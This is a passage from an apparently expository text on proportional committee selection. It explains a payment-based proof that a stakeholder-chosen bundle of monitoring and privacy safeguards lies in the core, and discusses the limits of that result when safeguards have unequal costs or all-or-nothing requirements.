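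The argument uses imaginary payments. Give each stakeholder one unit of money and let a safeguard cost $q = n/k$. A bundle is in the core if the stakeholders can divide their money in a way that meets four conditions:

1. Stakeholders pay only for approved safeguards in the bundle, and keep the rest of their money as a reserve.
2. Each stakeholder's reserve is at least as large as any single payment they make.
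3. No safeguard in the bundle receives more than $q$.
4. For each safeguard outside the bundle, its supporters' reserves add up to less than $q$.

In the example, each of the six pays 1/4 for each monitoring measure and keeps 1/4, and each of the four pays 1/3 for each privacy measure and keeps 1/3. The monitoring measures receive 1.5 each and the privacy measures 1.33, both below the price of 2. The supporters of any measure left out have kept a total of 1.5 or 1.33, which is also below the price.

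To see why these conditions are enough, suppose a group of $s$ stakeholders wanted to switch to a different set of $t$ safeguards. Let each member pay the same as before for each approved safeguard already in the current bundle, and their whole reserve for each approved one that is new. Every member gains more approved safeguards than they lose. By the second condition, each new one costs them at least as much as any they gave up, so the new ones make up for the lost payments, with at least one left over to account for the reserve. Each member therefore pays at least 1, and the group pays at least $s$. But no safeguard receives more than $q$, and the new ones receive less than $q$, so the total is below $qt$. Hence $s < qt$, and the group is too small to claim $t$ safeguards.

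The hard part is showing that some bundle always allows such payments. An older method, proportional approval voting, gives a stakeholder's first approved safeguard a value of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and picks the bundle with the highest total. If stakeholders spread their money evenly, the result meets every condition except the third, because a popular safeguard may receive too much. The new rule chooses the bundle and the payments together, and favors payments that are as even as the third condition allows. Finding the best bundle by this measure is hard, but swapping one safeguard at a time reaches a bundle in the core in a reasonable time.

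Even if the group can partly fund safeguards, the ordinary Nash product can fail, as it did for projects with spending limits. Goel and colleagues show how to correct the product by counting some fully funded safeguards at less than their full value.

A bundle works best when each safeguard does some good by itself. Suppose two stakeholders each need three particular safeguards, with no overlap, and the budget covers four. Each can claim two, so a bundle in the core must give two to each, which meets neither requirement. Giving one stakeholder all three would meet one requirement. An all-or-nothing requirement therefore causes the same problem for a proportional bundle as it does for a rotation.

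Real safeguards also differ in price, but the theorem assumes they all cost the same. The May paper by Becker and colleagues gives examples in which their earlier methods fail when costs differ. The value of a core bundle also depends on how well the number of approved safeguards measures safety. Two alarms that fail in the same power cut count as two, although they may protect people no better than one.
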